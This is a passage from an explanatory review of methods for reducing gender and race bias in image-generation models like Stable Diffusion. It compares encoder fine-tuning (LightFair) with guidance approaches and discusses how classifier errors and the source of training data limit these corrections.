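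A low discrepancy and a low FID do not guarantee good images either. On the CelebA-HQ model, an older editing method had a discrepancy of 0.001 and an FID of 37.40 for sex, close to score guidance's 0.001 and 34.61. But Parihar and colleagues found visible artefacts in the older method's images and describe the results as collapsed.

### Fine-tuning the text encoder

*LightFair* corrects Stable Diffusion by fine-tuning its text encoder with a small set of added weights. CLIP's embedding of "CEO", the list of numbers that represents the word, is closer to the average embedding of pictures of male CEOs than to that of female CEOs. Across 80 occupations, images tended to be more skewed when the gap between these two distances was larger. The fine-tuning makes the distances equal, while other terms in the loss keep the embedding near its original meaning and encourage equal image quality. The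 model generates the pictures itself, so this method also needs no labelled photographs.

*LightFair* uses the original encoder for the first quarter of the sampling steps and the fine-tuned one afterwards, arguing that gender appears late. Its own test suggests otherwise, since switching later than this left more bias because the attribute had already formed and was difficult to reverse.

Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 lowered its bias score for gender from 0.73 to 0.30 and for race from 0.54 to 0.18 (lower is better). These results come from prompts that all used one template, "Photo portrait of a/an" followed by an occupation. On a set of 30 more varied prompts from a web collection, the gender score fell only from 0.61 to 0.48. Fine-tuning can therefore work much better on the wording the developers had in mind than on what people actually type.

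The methods rank differently in this study than in the previous table. Fair Diffusion raised the gender score from 0.73 to 0.79, while distribution guidance lowered it to 0.41 and an earlier fine-tuning method called FinetuneFD lowered it to 0.38. The study's own method beat FinetuneFD by about as much as results varied between repeated runs. The studies used different prompts and measures, and each reported its own method as the best overall, so there is no reliable ranking yet.

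The practical differences between fine-tuning and guidance are clearer than their ranking. Fine-tuning takes extra compute only once, and afterwards the model generates single pictures at normal speed. *LightFair* reports about a quarter of the training burden of earlier methods. But the target is fixed until somebody repeats the training, and any damage affects every user of the model. Guidance lets each user choose a target, but takes extra time and memory for every image. The text version of score guidance, for example, computes gradients through both the diffusion network and CLIP. Both approaches require access to the model's internals, so customers of a closed service can only reword their prompts or discard pictures.

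### What the corrections still need from data

Most of these methods aim for equal shares according to a classifier, so the classifier's errors affect the result. One classifier in the section on measurement recognised 98.3% of men and 94.7% of women. If a developer used it to discard images until exactly half had the label "man", only about 48% of the remaining images would really show men. Distribution guidance has another source of error, because Parihar and colleagues trained its sex and race classifiers on images labelled by CLIP.

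The amount of labelled data required ranges from eight images per group for score guidance to the whole training set for a conditional model. Examples generated by the model itself reduce this requirement, but only for groups the model can already generate when prompted. These examples also reproduce the model's biases. If the model shows all female doctors as young, a correction based on its examples will also associate female doctors with youth.

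Generated images can also show men and women in equal numbers but differ in quality between the two groups. *LightFair* measured how closely pictures matched their descriptions and compared the results for men and women. FinetuneFD nearly halved the imbalance in numbers, but the gap in match quality grew from 1.90 to 2.31. With *LightFair*'s own method, the gap fell to 0.99.

Generated images of a smaller group can still be varied enough to be useful as training data. Parihar and colleagues trained a race classifier on 10,000 White faces and 1,000 Black ones, then added 9,000 Black faces generated with distribution guidance. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91% for Black women and from 70% to 91% for Black men, and fell by about two points for White people. The generator was trained on all of CelebA-HQ, which may have included Black faces missing from the classifier's training set. It could not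 have produced such varied images of a group with only a few training examples.
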